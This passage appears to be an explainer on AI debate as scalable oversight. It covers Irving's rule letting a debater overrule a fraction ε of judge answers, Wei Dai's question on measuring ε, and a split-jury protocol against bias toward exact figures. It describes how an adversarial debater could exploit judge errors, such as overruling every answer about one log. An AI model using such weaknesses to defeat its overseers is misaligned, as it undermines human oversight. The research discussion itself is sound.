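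Suppose the judge could face 1,000 questions about the software tests, and ε is 1%, so Bob may overrule ten answers. If Alice's case depends on one summary figure, Bob overrules the judge on that figure and wins. If she has 25 separate batches of test runs and needs a majority of them to support her, Bob can remove ten and she still has fifteen. The rule favours cases that don't depend on one number, however exact, but it also defeats a true claim that has only one piece of evidence.

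The value of ε depends on which questions are counted. A judge may be wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask but on far more of those that trained debaters raise. Irving points out that developers can see which questions debaters raise by watching them, although the judge's error rate on those questions remains an assumption. Bob's set of questions would also be too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it, each time a question comes up, whether to overrule the judge. The copy would have to anticipate a great deal, and Irving is not sure how to avoid that.

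In the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. Irving replies that larger teams with more time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly, which he calls "not amazing". Another objection is that Bob might need to overrule only the few answers that matter. If ε were 1% of all questions about software, he could overrule every answer about this one log, and Alice could never win.

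Irving's rule is meant for errors whose location is unknown, but the errors caused by a preference for exact figures are partly predictable, since anyone can see which questions contain such a figure. A protocol could therefore show the exact version of a debate to four of nine jurors and a rounded version to the other five. If the exact figure is on the wrong side, the majority of the nine would be wrong 22% of the time, compared with 45% if all nine saw the exact version. Over many debates, the gap between the two groups' verdicts would also measure how much the precision was swaying jurors. The gap would not show whether the figure was true, and jurors who saw the rounded version would still lack the digit that decides a close case.
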